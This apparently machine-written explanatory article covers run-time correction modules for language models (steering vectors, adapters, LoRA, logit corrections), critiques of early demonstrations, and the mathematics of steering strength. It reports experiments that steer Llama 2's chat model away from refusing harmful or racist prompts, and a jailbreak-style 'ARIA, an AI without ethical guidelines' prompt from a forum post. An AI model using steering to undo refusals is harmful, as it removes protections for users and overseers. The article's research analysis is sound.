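# Correction modules inside language models: how they change outputs at run time, what they cost and what they disturb

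## What a correction module is and where it attaches

A correction module is a small component that developers add to a trained language model to change its output during generation. The weights of this model, called the host model, usually stay unchanged. The module instead acts on the intermediate numbers that the host computes on the way to each word, the scores that determine the word, or the text itself. Developers use such modules to fix factual errors, reduce toxic language, strengthen refusals of dangerous requests and shift tone.

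Correction modules grew out of work on reusing one large model for many tasks. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted small trainable "adapters" between the layers of BERT, an early Google language model, and left the original network frozen. Later researchers used similar parts to change how a model behaves. Speed makes this approach attractive, because a company that discovers a new way of tricking its model into harmful answers may want a fix before it can collect data and retrain.

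### How a transformer produces the next token

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, called the token's activation or hidden state, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, each list holds 1,536 numbers and the stack has 35 layers.

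A layer has two parts. The attention block copies information from earlier tokens into the current one. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each token's numbers separately. Neither part overwrites the hidden state; each adds its result to what is already there. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer computes

a = h + Attention(h)

h_next = a + MLP(a)

The running sum is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and through which all layers exchange information. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream until another layer cancels it. They also found hints that some parts of the network do this by reading a piece of information and writing out its negative. A correction module's addition can therefore reach every later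 layer, but a later layer can also cancel it.

After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding converts the hidden state into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Gemma 4 E2B has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The system then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole computation again for the next one. A change at one token can therefore affect later tokens both through attention, which draws on the altered hidden states, and through the token the system picked, which is now part of the text.

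Not every large model still keeps a single running sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model family, describes a residual stream several times the usual width, made up of parallel streams that learned matrices mix at each step. A correction module for such a model needs a rule for which stream to write to. The mixing may matter less in the upper layers. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examined the 43-layer DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that in layers 22 to 42 the mixing matrices stay close to the identity, so each stream passes through the mixing almost unchanged.

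### The general form of an internal correction

Most modules that act inside the host fit one formula:

h′ = h + g(h)·f(h)

Here h is the hidden state at the injection point, where the module writes. The function f computes the proposed change, and the gate g is a number that sets how much of that change the module applies. A gate of 0 leaves h unchanged, and a gate of 1 applies the full change. The gate can be a fixed setting, a number learned in training, or the output of a probe, which is a small classifier that reads activations without changing them.

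The simplest choice of f is a constant, f(h) = v for every input h. The list v is then called a steering vector. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called activation addition, in which v is the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts. The paper compares such vectors to "virtual bias terms". The comparison is exact when v is added to the output of a linear layer, which computes Wh + b, where W is a weight matrix and b is a fixed list called the bias. As *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out, adding a multiple of v to this output gives the same result as adding it to b.

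A low-rank module computes a change that depends on the input:

f(h) = W_up·φ(W_down·h)

The matrix W_down reduces the d numbers of the hidden state to r numbers, where r, the rank, is much smaller than d. The function φ applies a nonlinear change, for example by setting negative values to zero, and W_up expands the result back to d numbers. Houlsby and colleagues built their adapters this way and initialized the weights close to zero, so that the untrained module barely changed the host model's behavior. They reported that training could fail when the initial weights were too far from zero.

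The shared form is older than the current interest in steering. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) described several model adaptation methods as learned modifications added to hidden states, some of them with a gate.

### A worked example

In a toy example, the host model's hidden states have three numbers and its vocabulary has two words, "Canberra" and "Sydney". The prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the hidden state after the last layer is h = (2, −1, 0.5). The unembedding uses the second number as the score for Canberra and the third as the score for Sydney. Canberra therefore scores −1 and Sydney 0.5, and softmax gives Sydney a probability of about 82%.

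We now add a rank-one module just before the unembedding. Its W_down is the row (1, 1, 2), its φ sets negative numbers to zero, and its W_up is the column (0, 0.5, −1).

1. The module multiplies and sums: 2·1 + (−1)·1 + 0.5·2 = 2.
2. The value is positive, so φ leaves it at 2.
3. W_up turns it into the change f(h) = (0, 1, −2).

With the gate open (g = 1), the new state is h′ = (2, 0, −1.5). Canberra scores 0 and Sydney scores −1.5, so Canberra's probability rises to about 82%. With the gate closed (g = 0), the state stays at (2, −1, 0.5) and the host answers Sydney as before. A gate of 0.5 gives (2, −0.5, −0.5), which ties the two cities.

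A different input shows why f matters as much as g. For h = (−2, 1, 0), the first step gives −1, which φ turns into 0, so the module adds nothing even with the gate fully open. Without φ, it would have added (0, −0.5, 1), a push towards Sydney. A steering vector fixed at (0, 1, −2) would have pushed this state as hard as the other one. Because the module has rank one, its changes all lie along the same line and can vary only in size and sign. A higher-rank module can make changes in more directions.

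### Four places to attach a module

| Place | What the module reads | What it changes | What the host still runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between layers | The hidden state at one layer | The residual stream | All later layers, the unembedding and the choice of token |
| On a weight matrix | The input to that matrix | The output of that matrix | The rest of the layer and everything above it |
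| At the logits | Usually the final hidden state, or the scores themselves | The token scores | Softmax and the choice of token |
| After the text | The prompt and the finished draft | The text | Nothing, unless the module sends the draft back to the host |

"Between layers" can refer to several points. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared injection before the MLP, directly after it, and after the whole layer, once the layer's result has rejoined the residual stream. They worked out which effects of retraining small changes at each point can reproduce. Retraining can alter the MLP's last matrix, which adds a term to the output that an injection after the MLP can supply but one before it cannot. But in the Llama model they measured, the MLP's output was only 40–70% of the size of the layer's full output, so a module that works on this path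 alone misses what attention and the earlier layers contributed. Their analysis therefore favours injection after the whole layer.

The usual module on a weight matrix is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) replaces W₀x with W₀x + BAx, where W₀ is the frozen original matrix and A and B are two thin trainable ones. The added term resembles the low-rank module above without φ. Because there is no φ, the update is a single matrix, BA, with the same shape as W₀, so an engineer can add it to W₀ and later subtract it. Merging a LoRA in effect produces an edited model, while keeping it separate lets an operator switch it on for one request and off for the next. A module with φ or an input-dependent gate can't be folded into a single matrix, so it has to run as an extra step.

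A module at the logits can use everything the host has computed, but almost no host computation follows it. In *Safe Error Correction for Language Models*, Kishore (2026) built nearly the same gated low-rank module for two places in Gemma 4 E2B. One version writes to the hidden state at layer 7, and 27 frozen layers then process the result. The other reads the final hidden state and adds its correction to the logits. The logit version needs about 34 million parameters at rank 128, compared with 1.6 million at rank 512 for the layer 7 version, because its W_up must produce a value for each of the 262,144 tokens.

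Other corrections at the logits use whole models to compute the change. DExperts, one of the methods described in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), runs two extra language models at every step, one trained on desirable text and the other on undesirable text. It shifts the host model's scores towards tokens to which the first model gives higher probability.

Modules that work on finished text, such as correctors that rewrite a draft, operate furthest from the host model's computation. They can take the whole answer into account, including an error that becomes visible only in the last sentence, but they have no access to the hidden states that produced the answer.

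Where a module attaches also determines who can use it. In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) sort methods by whether they act on the input, the internals or the output, and note that changing the internals requires a model with open weights. They say the same of all output methods, because these need access to the logits. That seems too strict for a corrector that reads only the finished text, since someone without access to the weights or logits could attach one to any chatbot.

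### How a module gets its correction

A steering vector may need no training, since it can be computed by running the host a few times and doing a subtraction. A low-rank module is trained on examples, usually correct answers that the module should make more probable. This training changes the module's numbers but not the host's weights.

Many developers add a stage of direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and favours the preferred one over the rejected one. Kishore used correct answers as the preferred ones and the host's own mistakes as the rejected ones. The quantity to minimize was

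−log σ(β·[log p(preferred) − log p(rejected)])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β, here 0.1, sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Standard DPO also measures both probabilities against a reference copy of the model, which discourages large departures from it. Kishore's version leaves the reference out.

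A KL penalty also restrains the module, but directly. It increases the training loss whenever the corrected token probabilities move away from the host's original ones. For one token, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over the vocabulary of p_host·log(p_host/p_corrected). In the Canberra example it is zero with the gate closed and about 0.95 with the gate open. Kishore multiplied the penalty by 0.1 during the first stage of training, so a flip of that size would add about 0.095 to the loss, which a real gain in accuracy can easily outweigh. The penalty is computed only on the training text, so it does not directly train the module on kinds of prompts that never appear there.

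### How this differs from retraining and prompting

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compare a model's computation to a path through a landscape. Retraining reshapes the landscape, prompting changes the starting point, and steering deflects the path along the way. They recommend retraining for global, lasting changes, prompting for quick, exploratory ones, and steering for those that are temporary or depend on context. They based their ratings of the methods on a reading of earlier papers and call the ratings "indicative rather than definitive".

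The boundary between correction modules and retraining is not sharp. Xu and colleagues write weight changes, LoRA and steering vectors as versions of one equation, and a steering vector stored permanently in the bias is a small weight edit. In practice, a correction module differs because it remains a separate part that can be switched on and off. Modules at the end of a layer, at least, also differ mathematically from retraining the MLP's output matrix, and neither method can reproduce everything the other does. Adila and colleagues show that such a module acts on the sum of the layer's input and the MLP's output, whereas retraining the matrix changes only the MLP's contribution to that sum.

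Prompting needs no access to the model's internals. An instruction such as "check your facts" enters as ordinary tokens, and the host processes it as it was trained to process instructions. But the instruction takes up space in the context, and Ostermann and colleagues note that results can vary with its wording. A module uses no context space and does not depend on phrasing, but it writes numbers into places where only the host's own layers wrote during the host's training.

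### Three claims for correction modules

Advocates claim that a module needs few resources. Turner and colleagues call activation addition lightweight because it needs only a pair of prompts and no optimization, and Kishore's larger module has 0.73% as many parameters as the text part of its host. But a parameter count leaves out much of the computation and memory a module can require. DExperts, for example, keeps the host frozen but runs two more models for every token. Si and colleagues reviewed 27 papers on training-free methods and found that only a few reported running time or memory.

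They also claim that an operator can turn a module up, turn it down or remove it. The claim is safest for removal, because a host with unchanged weights computes exactly as before on any new conversation. Removing a module mid-conversation, however, leaves the tokens it influenced in the context. Xu and colleagues found that stronger settings moved the output further towards the target but, past a narrow range, made it less coherent or less relevant to the task.

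The third claim is that the module leaves the rest of the model intact. Kishore's argument that a frozen host has "nothing to forget" is true of its weights, but freezing the weights does not guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same. The LoRA in the same experiments also left every original weight frozen, yet the model did markedly worse on general tests of knowledge and reading comprehension when the LoRA was switched on.

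## Early demonstrations of one network writing into another

Between 2020 and 2024, three projects showed that numbers computed outside a language model's normal run could change what it wrote. The models they used are now obsolete, but later modules reuse the projects' designs. The main problem they encountered, repetitive or incoherent text, also persists.

### Neural Programming Interfaces (2020)

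Training GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on one narrow task can make it worse at others. In *Towards Neural Programming Interfaces* (2020), Brown, Wingate and colleagues tried to avoid this by leaving GPT-2's weights unchanged and training a second network to adjust its activations. They called this network a Neural Programming Interface, or NPI, after the interfaces through which one computer program controls another.

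GPT-2, the host, runs twice. In the first run it continues a prompt for 10 or 15 steps, and the NPI reads the activations of two layers at each step. The NPI then uses the whole sequence to compute one change for each activation. GPT-2 processes the prompt again with these changes added to the same two layers. Brown and colleagues chose whole sequences because a module that worked on one token at a time might simply learn to make GPT-2 repeat the target word.

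To create training data, the researchers ran GPT-2 hundreds of thousands of times on text from Wikipedia, Reddit and books. They stored the activations and labelled each sequence 1 if the resulting text contained the target, such as the word "cat", and 0 otherwise. They needed the activations as well as the text because choosing a token is an all-or-nothing step, and the training signal cannot pass backwards through it to the module.

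Two more networks supplied that signal. A content classifier, Y, read a sequence of activations and estimated whether the text would contain the target. A discriminator, Z, learned to tell GPT-2's natural activations from altered ones. The NPI trained against Z, in the style of the generative adversarial networks then common in image generation, and minimized

E = γ·BCE(Z(S′), 0) + α·BCE(Y(S′), target) + β·MSE(S′, S)

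Here S is the natural activations and S′ the altered ones. BCE, binary cross-entropy, is small when a network's estimate agrees with the label beside it. Z's label for natural activations is 0, so the first term falls when Z classifies the altered ones as natural. The second term falls when Y's estimate of the content matches the target, which is 1 to induce a word and 0 to avoid it. The third term is the mean squared difference between S and S′, and it discourages large changes. In some experiments the team also kept retraining Y on fresh output, because the NPI could otherwise exploit weaknesses in Y.

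On 1,000 prompts for which plain GPT-2 never wrote "cat", the NPI got the word into 47.6% of outputs after training on about 70,000 examples, and into 33.3% after training on only 691. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on about 50,000 sentences containing "cat" got it into 0.2%. That comparison favors the NPI, because its loss directly rewarded the word's appearance, while fine-tuning only taught GPT-2 to continue such sentences. A fairer comparison is with Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), a 2019 method that adjusts activations using a classifier's gradients. The table gives the share of 500 outputs that contained the target and, in brackets, the average fluency rating out of 5 from paid online raters.

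| Task | Plain GPT-2 | NPI | PPLM | Word-probability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce "cat" | 0% (3.45) | 48.8% (3.39) | 23.2% (3.63) | 0% (4.14) |
| Avoid "cat" | 38.8% (3.60) | 11.2% (3.61) | 10.0% (2.81) | 0.6% (4.01) |
| Avoid offensive terms | 28.4% (2.91) | 17.6% (2.94) | 17.0% (2.39) | 16.6% (3.45) |

The NPI inserted the word about twice as often as PPLM. It was no better at avoidance than the rule in the last column, which doesn't change the activations and acts only when GPT-2 picks a token. The rule never produced "cat", which is odd because Brown and colleagues describe it as selecting the word whenever its probability exceeds zero, and softmax never gives exactly zero. Their filter, which keeps only the most likely token, had probably already removed "cat". If so, we can learn little from this result about how well a module at the logits could insert a word.

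The effect was also smaller when the target covered more words. In separate tests, an NPI cut the use of two racial slurs from 52.1% of outputs to 0.5%, and of four gender slurs from 90.2% to 10.3%. With a list of 116 offensive terms, the rate fell only from 88.4% to 58.0%. NPIs also targeted word length, which a list of banned words can't capture well. One lowered the average from 3.82 characters to 2.90 and another raised it to 4.10, with fluency ratings slightly below GPT-2's.

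NeurIPS published four referees' reports on *Towards Neural Programming Interfaces* (2020). Two referees objected that the experiments used only GPT-2. One wanted more human evaluation, and another called the word "cat" too narrow a test of control and asked for simple baselines. Several found the NPI's sample texts repetitive or less coherent than GPT-2's own. One wondered whether the changes might push activations outside the range the layers were trained on, which is the problem the discriminator was meant to prevent. The published version added the comparisons with PPLM and the word-probability rule, but its experiments still used only GPT-2.

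The published ratings support the worry about human evaluation. In the "cat" insertion test, the word-probability rule never inserted the word, and its outputs showed no measurable shift in meaning from GPT-2's. The two sets of texts must have been nearly the same, yet raters gave one set 4.14 and the other 3.45. The NPI's rating on that test differed from GPT-2's by 0.06, less than a tenth of that gap, so these ratings cannot show whether the NPI preserved fluency. Brown and colleagues warned that an NPI could ruin the output entirely or change it too little, and that nobody should rely on one as a final quality check.

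### Activation addition (2023)

Turner and colleagues did away with the second network. In activation addition the host itself supplies the numbers, in five steps:

1. The user picks two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pads the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. The host runs on each prompt, and the system records the activations that enter a chosen layer.
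3. The system subtracts the second set from the first.
4. It multiplies the difference by a strength c, usually below 15.
5. It adds the result to the activations of the user's prompt at the same layer, starting at the first token, and the host carries on from there.

If "Love" gave (3, 1) at some position and "Hate" gave (1, 2), the difference would be (2, −1), and a strength of 5 would add (10, −5). Short prompts like these directly change only the first few positions of the user's text, and attention carries the change to all later positions.

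Their running example was a "weddings" vector for GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, made by subtracting the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings". Adding the vector at layer 6, where it worked best, raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. It also worked at the first layer, but its effect weakened after layer 6. The vector made the model better at predicting real sentences about weddings, and its predictions of unrelated sentences stayed about as good as before.

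Turner and colleagues state in their abstract that the method works "while preserving performance on off-target tasks". Their evidence came mainly from ConceptNet, a set of 29,774 general knowledge sentences in which the model must supply a missing last word. With the weddings vector switched on, the correct word appeared among the model's top guesses about as often as without it. This test covered only one vector and the recall of single words, and the team notes that they did not examine reasoning.

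The vectors that pushed against the tone of a text made the output less fluent. Turner and colleagues had Llama-3-8B, a Meta model, continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. The vector raised the success rate from 41.7% to 66.9%, but it also raised disfluency, measured by how improbable another language model found the text, from 6.1 to 15.2. The continuations also drifted further from the original reviews. In OPT, another Meta model, a vector meant to reduce toxicity lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 and raised disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8. Neither of these vectors went through the ConceptNet test, so the evidence of preserved performance comes from a vector that was unlikely to disturb factual recall.

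The comparisons with rival methods are weaker than those with the unsteered model. The team copied several rivals' scores from earlier papers whose experiments sampled from all possible tokens. Its own runs sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 30% of the probability, which tends to produce smoother text even without steering. The paper's claim to beat prompting, which scored 54.3 for disfluency with OPT, therefore mixes the effect of the vector with the effect of sampling.

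Turner and colleagues disclose that they tried various prompt pairs until some worked, showed the most striking of three continuations for each, and left out one of twelve vectors because its results were unimpressive. They also list vectors that failed. The examples show what a vector can do when it works, but an operator would also need to know how often a new prompt pair fails.

### The Injectable Realignment Model (2024)

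*The Mysterious Case of Neuron 1512* (2024), by Smith, Baker and colleagues, again used a trained second network. The team, which included one of the inventors of the NPI, built its Injectable Realignment Model (IRM) mainly to study the host, Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat. They trained a module to make Llama 2 sound angry or sad, then looked at where the module wrote its largest numbers, hoping to find the parts of the host tied to those emotions.

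The IRM reads only the output of the attention block in Llama 2's first layer, and adds a separate list of numbers to the attention output in each of the 32 layers. It therefore has to compute even its change to the top layer from first-layer output, before the host has done most of its processing. It has 2.1 billion parameters, nearly a third as many as its host, which is large for something meant to be a small attachment. About 1.6 billion of them are in its last layer, which must produce 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers for every token.

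The team had Llama 2 answer questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, in an angry, sad or neutral tone, producing 60,000 question–answer pairs for each tone. They then trained the IRM to make these answers more probable, keeping Llama 2's weights frozen. Unlike the NPI's training, this used no discriminator and no penalty for moving far from the host's normal activations.

The outputs had the intended tone, but their language was broken. The angry version produced capital letters and strings of punctuation, and the sad version used phrases such as "oh dear". When asked how many apples fit in a basket, the neutral version answered "8 app fit a basket", and the sad version answered "3. app". Smith and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which did not account for how far the new text strayed from the host's default behaviour.

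That explanation doesn't fully account for the neutral version. Llama 2 had written the neutral answers itself, so the module had little to change, yet the text was still garbled. In several samples, about every other token seems to be missing, and the paper mentions completions such as "Roses are Violets are blue". A training target misaligned by one token could produce this pattern, as could adding untested numbers in all 32 layers at once. The paper includes no experiment that distinguishes between these possible causes.

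### Neuron 1512

Smith and colleagues plotted the IRM's outputs as heat maps, with a row for each of the host's layers and a column for each of the 4,096 positions in its activations. The maps showed vertical stripes, meaning that the module wrote similar values to the same position in many layers, whereas the researchers had expected the pattern to depend on the emotion. One stripe, at position 1512, appeared in almost every map, across 24 training runs, five datasets, two random seeds and seven prompts.

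They explain this by noting that the residual connections let everything the IRM adds at position 1512 accumulate in the running sum, and that the unembedding then multiplies this position by a weight for each token in the vocabulary. For several tokens, these weights were about ten times as large as those at most other positions. The largest belonged to short, common English tokens.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could give a module a large effect on the output. It leaves out the rescaling before the unembedding. If the IRM adds 0.1 at position 1512 in each of 32 layers, and nothing cancels it, the running sum there grows by 3.2. If a token's weight at that position is 0.5, its logit rises by 3.2 × 0.5 = 1.6, which multiplies its odds relative to an unaffected token by about five. With a more typical weight of 0.05, the logit rises by 0.16 and the odds by only 17%. Training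 tends to find positions with large weights, because small changes there have large effects on the loss.

On this account, position 1512 exerts a general control over common words. The stripe was strongest for anger, but it also appeared with the neutral answers, Wikipedia articles and books, which fits this account better than the idea that 1512 stores emotion. Smith and colleagues call the special influence of position 1512 "far from proven" and concede that the pattern might be an artefact of the broken text. A direct test would set the module's output at 1512 to zero and check whether the angry tone disappears, but the paper reports no such test.

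Research on other unusually large activations partly supports this explanation. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), by Sun, Chen and colleagues, found enormous values in Llama-2-7B itself at positions 1415 and 2533, but only for the first token and the first full stop or line break. Position 1512 is not one of these, so those values do not directly explain the stripe. But *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such values mostly arise in the first few layers and then persist through the residual connections, as the first part of the explanation requires.

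The best evidence for the second part comes from Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They searched the last layer of eight models, not including Llama 2, for positions with extreme values on at least half of all inputs. In Pythia-12B, an open research model, they found 36 such positions out of 5,120. Setting those 36 to zero cut the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly from 43.0% to 34.3%, while removing 36 random positions had almost no effect. When they kept only the 36, the model's two most common predictions were "the" and "a", which together made up about 41% of all its predictions.

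### What one host can establish

Macocco and colleagues also show that a result from one host may not hold in others. Five of their eight models behaved like Pythia, but in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B removing the extreme positions hardly affected accuracy, and a StableLM model deviated in a different way. Testing only Pythia or only OPT would therefore have given a misleading picture of how general the mechanism is. The index 1512 is specific to Llama 2, because what each position does depends on the model's training.

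A demonstration on one model can establish that a method is possible, but not how often it works, how strong an intervention a different host can tolerate, or whether the design is better than a simpler one. Before 2020 it was not obvious that a finished network would still produce sentences after outside values were written into its middle layers, and the NPI showed that GPT-2 could. Turner and colleagues went further by repeating their weddings-style demonstrations on two other models and running the sentiment and toxicity tests on OPT and Llama 3. The loss of fluency differed a good deal between those two hosts, which a single-host study could not have revealed.

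Failures on one host are just as hard to generalize. The IRM's garbled answers do not prove that writing to every layer is a bad idea, because Smith and colleagues used a different loss, host and set of injection points from the NPI's. To find the cause, an experimenter would hold two of these fixed and vary the third. Claims that a module disturbs nothing are also hard to generalize, because a test can find damage only in the abilities it measures. How a host's later layers react to added numbers has since become its own subject of study.

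### Proposals that run ahead of their evidence

Demonstrations like these have inspired designs with much larger ambitions. *Zero-Shot Alignment* (2026), a forum post from April 2026, describes an adapter of about 4.7 million parameters for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. The adapter sits just before the unembedding and passes the hidden states through two attention heads. The positive head uses softmax, so its weights over the earlier tokens always sum to 1 and the tokens compete for them. The negative head uses a sigmoid, which weighs each token separately, and is supposed to pick up what the model has set aside. A gate g combines the results p and n:

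logic vector = g·p − (1 − g)·n

The length of this vector serves as a "dissonance" score, and the adapter also uses the vector to steer the output.

The post's boldest claim is that the adapter detects harm without any training. In one scenario, Phi-2 ran a power grid and received instructions to cut the supply to places such as a home for elderly people, without being told that people were dying. With random weights, the negative head gave a warning signal at 14 of 17 steps. The post includes no matching run with harmless instructions, so this result can't distinguish a head that detects harm from one that gives a warning at almost every step of any task.

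The formula suggests that the score could rise simply because the text gets longer, unless the code corrects for length. With random parameters, the sigmoid gives each token a weight of roughly 0.5, so the weights total about 10 for a 20-token text and about 100 for a 200-token text, while softmax weights total 1 at any length. A quick test on harmful and harmless prompts of equal length would show whether length explains the rise.

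The steering results are no more convincing. When a prompt told Phi-2 to act as "ARIA", an AI without ethical guidelines, the steered model ended up repeating the word "No". The post counts this as a success because the average danger score fell from 0.5335 to 0.5328, although the peak score rose from 0.95 to 26.13. It also treats repetition in general as a sign that the adapter is blocking a dangerous path. But steering a model too strongly commonly causes repetition too, and the NPI's referees had noticed a milder form of it.

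The "measurement problem" described in the post is a real difficulty. Once the adapter changes a token, every later reading comes from a model responding to altered text, so nobody can tell whether the host would have avoided the harm anyway. A simple partial remedy is to run the adapter only as a probe and compare that run with the steered one.

Bombaerts, Delisse and Kaymak (2025) make a more philosophical proposal in *Morality in AI*. They argue that developers should build moral processing into the architecture instead of relying mainly on training and rules. They base this processing on the philosopher Iris Murdoch's idea of "loving attention", which she illustrated with a mother-in-law who learns to see her son's wife more justly. The mother-in-law first sees the younger woman as "vulgar" and "noisy", and later as refreshingly simple and cheerful.

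Bombaerts and colleagues express this change of view as arithmetic on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. They subtract the embedding of "noisy" from that of "gay", do the same for three more of Murdoch's pairs, and average the four differences. In effect, they propose a steering vector. Adding it to the representation of a person should produce a more generous view of that person. They also suggest LoRA modules on the attention block and special tokens that direct the model towards signs of vulnerability or harm.

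The essay reports no experiment, and its graph of what such vectors might look like is fictitious. Bombaerts and colleagues write that the work "demonstrates the feasibility" of the approach, but acknowledge that it lacks the technical depth for practical use. They also recognize the main philosophical danger, that the vector might change only the style of the output. The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example looks again and finds that she had been unfair, whereas a fixed vector makes the same shift whether or not the first judgement was right. Bombaerts and colleagues themselves raise the case of a violent dictator. An obvious first experiment would be to give the steered model accurate accounts of cruel people and check whether it still recognizes the cruelty.

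Four months later, Bombaerts (2026), in *From Morality Installation in LLMs to LLMs in Morality-as-a-System*, argued against treating morality as a plug-in. In this view, a deployed model's moral behaviour comes from seven interacting parts, including the training data, system prompt, moderation and user interface, and it can drift after release. If so, a vector that passed every test on the host model alone could behave differently under a new system prompt. This prediction is testable, but the paper is also conceptual and contains no experiments.

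## Mathematical results on how strong a correction can be

In the early demonstrations, researchers found workable strengths by trial and error and could not calculate in advance where a correction would start to damage unrelated answers. Later work derives such limits mathematically. The derivations hold only if the host model meets certain conditions, which experiments have only partly confirmed.

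### Linear gain and quadratic loss

In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) analysed steering vectors added at several layers with a common strength s. They defined alignment as the probability of an acceptable response minus the probability of an unacceptable one, so it ranges from −1 to 1. They defined helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question, such as one about international law. They concluded that alignment grows about linearly with s while helpfulness falls about quadratically, so a small s should improve alignment more than it reduces helpfulness.

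Both parts of the result assume that the change in the final hidden state grows in proportion to s. The alignment part also assumes that this change favours every acceptable token over every unacceptable one, by at least m·s in their logits. The odds of an acceptable token then grow by a factor of at least e^(m·s). As a score, this becomes

alignment ≥ tanh(m·s/2 + arctanh(B₀))

where B₀ is the score without steering and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The theorem as printed leaves out the division by 2, but the proof includes it, and so does a direct calculation from the odds.

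A host that responds acceptably 25% of the time has a score of −0.5. If m = 1, its guaranteed score is about −0.05 at strength s = 1, 0.42 at s = 2, 0.74 at s = 3 and 0.90 at s = 4. The first two steps add almost equal amounts, and then the curve flattens. For a host that almost never responds acceptably, the nearly linear part of the curve starts at a higher strength. If the host starts at 1%, the first unit of strength guarantees acceptable responses only 2.7% of the time.

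The quadratic loss depends on a different assumption, that the vector randomly changes the logits of the likely answers to an unrelated question. Suppose the correct answer has a 50% probability and two wrong answers have 25% each. If the vector raises the logit of one wrong answer by x and lowers the other's by x, the probability of the correct answer becomes 1/(1 + cosh x), where cosh x is the average of e^x and e^(−x). This probability falls by 0.8 percentage points at x = 0.25, by 3.0 at x = 0.5 and by 10.7 at x = 1, so doubling x roughly quadruples the loss. The changes to the two wrong answers cancel to a first approximation, but the exponential adds slightly more to the rising answer than it takes from the falling one. On a single question, the random changes may also raise the probability of the correct answer, so the quadratic curve describes an average over many questions.

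The formal theorem is weaker than this picture suggests:

P(correct) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)·q·(1 + k²s²/2))

Here P₀ is the host's original probability of answering correctly, k measures how fast the noise grows with s, and q is at most 0.5. Because q is so small, the limit starts above P₀ and drops below it only when k·s exceeds about 1.4. With the values of k that Wolf and colleagues fitted to their data (0.33 to 0.66), s must be at least 2.1 to 4.3 for this to happen. At lower strengths, the theorem doesn't rule out a vector that does no harm. The case for a quadratic loss at low strengths therefore comes from the averaging argument and the experiments.

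Those experiments mainly used Llama 2 13B. Wolf and colleagues steered the untuned version towards refusing harmful instructions and rejecting racist statements, and steered the chat version in the opposite direction. A strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of the alignment score in each case. The same vectors also lowered the probability of correct answers to multiple-choice questions. That probability peaked near zero strength and fell along a roughly parabolic curve towards the 25% expected from guessing. Wolf and colleagues describe the decrease at a strength of 2.5 as "still not too great". A programming test gave a similar curve.

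They also tested the random-noise assumption directly. For each question, they took the ten most likely tokens and measured how the vector changed their logits relative to the correct answer's. The differences roughly formed a bell curve whose width grew in proportion to s. But the questions were about law, genetics and computer science, so the test does not cover questions close to the steered behaviours, racism and harmful instructions, where the vector might push consistently in one direction.

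The support for the linear gain is less direct. In the test on harmful instructions, the host always chose its most likely token, so its response to any one instruction flipped at some strength. The average over 100 instructions rose steadily because the flips came at different strengths. An operator testing one particular attack would therefore see a sudden change. The estimates of m also disagree. Fitting the curve gave 0.5 to 3, while measuring how far the vector separated the tokens gave 0.1 to 0.4. If the fit used the printed formula, restoring the missing division by 2 doubles the fitted values and widens the gap. Wolf and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the direct estimate, which covers the full range of strengths, whereas most of the change in alignment happens in a narrower range.

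They go further and present the result as a guarantee that a strong enough vector produces an acceptable response to any adversarial prompt. For longer responses, the condition must hold at every token, and the required strength grows with the logarithm of the length. With m = 1 and a host that starts at 25%, their formula requires a strength of about 4.1 for a 95% chance of one acceptable token, and about 8.7 for a hundred tokens in a row. That is far into the range where they expect helpfulness to drop steeply. They also assume that the change is proportional to s, but confirmed this only for small strengths. Llama models rescale the final hidden state before the unembedding, which limits its length, so the change can't keep growing with s and the guarantee for arbitrarily strong attacks doesn't follow.

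### The best strength

Wolf and colleagues do not calculate an optimal strength, but one follows from their result if the gain is a·s and the loss is b·s², in the same units. The net benefit is

U(s) = a·s − b·s²

The net benefit, a·s − b·s², has slope a − 2b·s, which is zero at strength s* = a/(2b). This point is a maximum because the second derivative, −2b, is negative. The net benefit there is a²/(4b), and it falls back to zero at s = a/b, twice the best strength.

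With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the best strength is 0.6/(2 × 0.3) = 1:

| Strength s | Gain 0.6·s | Loss 0.3·s² | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 2.70 | −0.90 |

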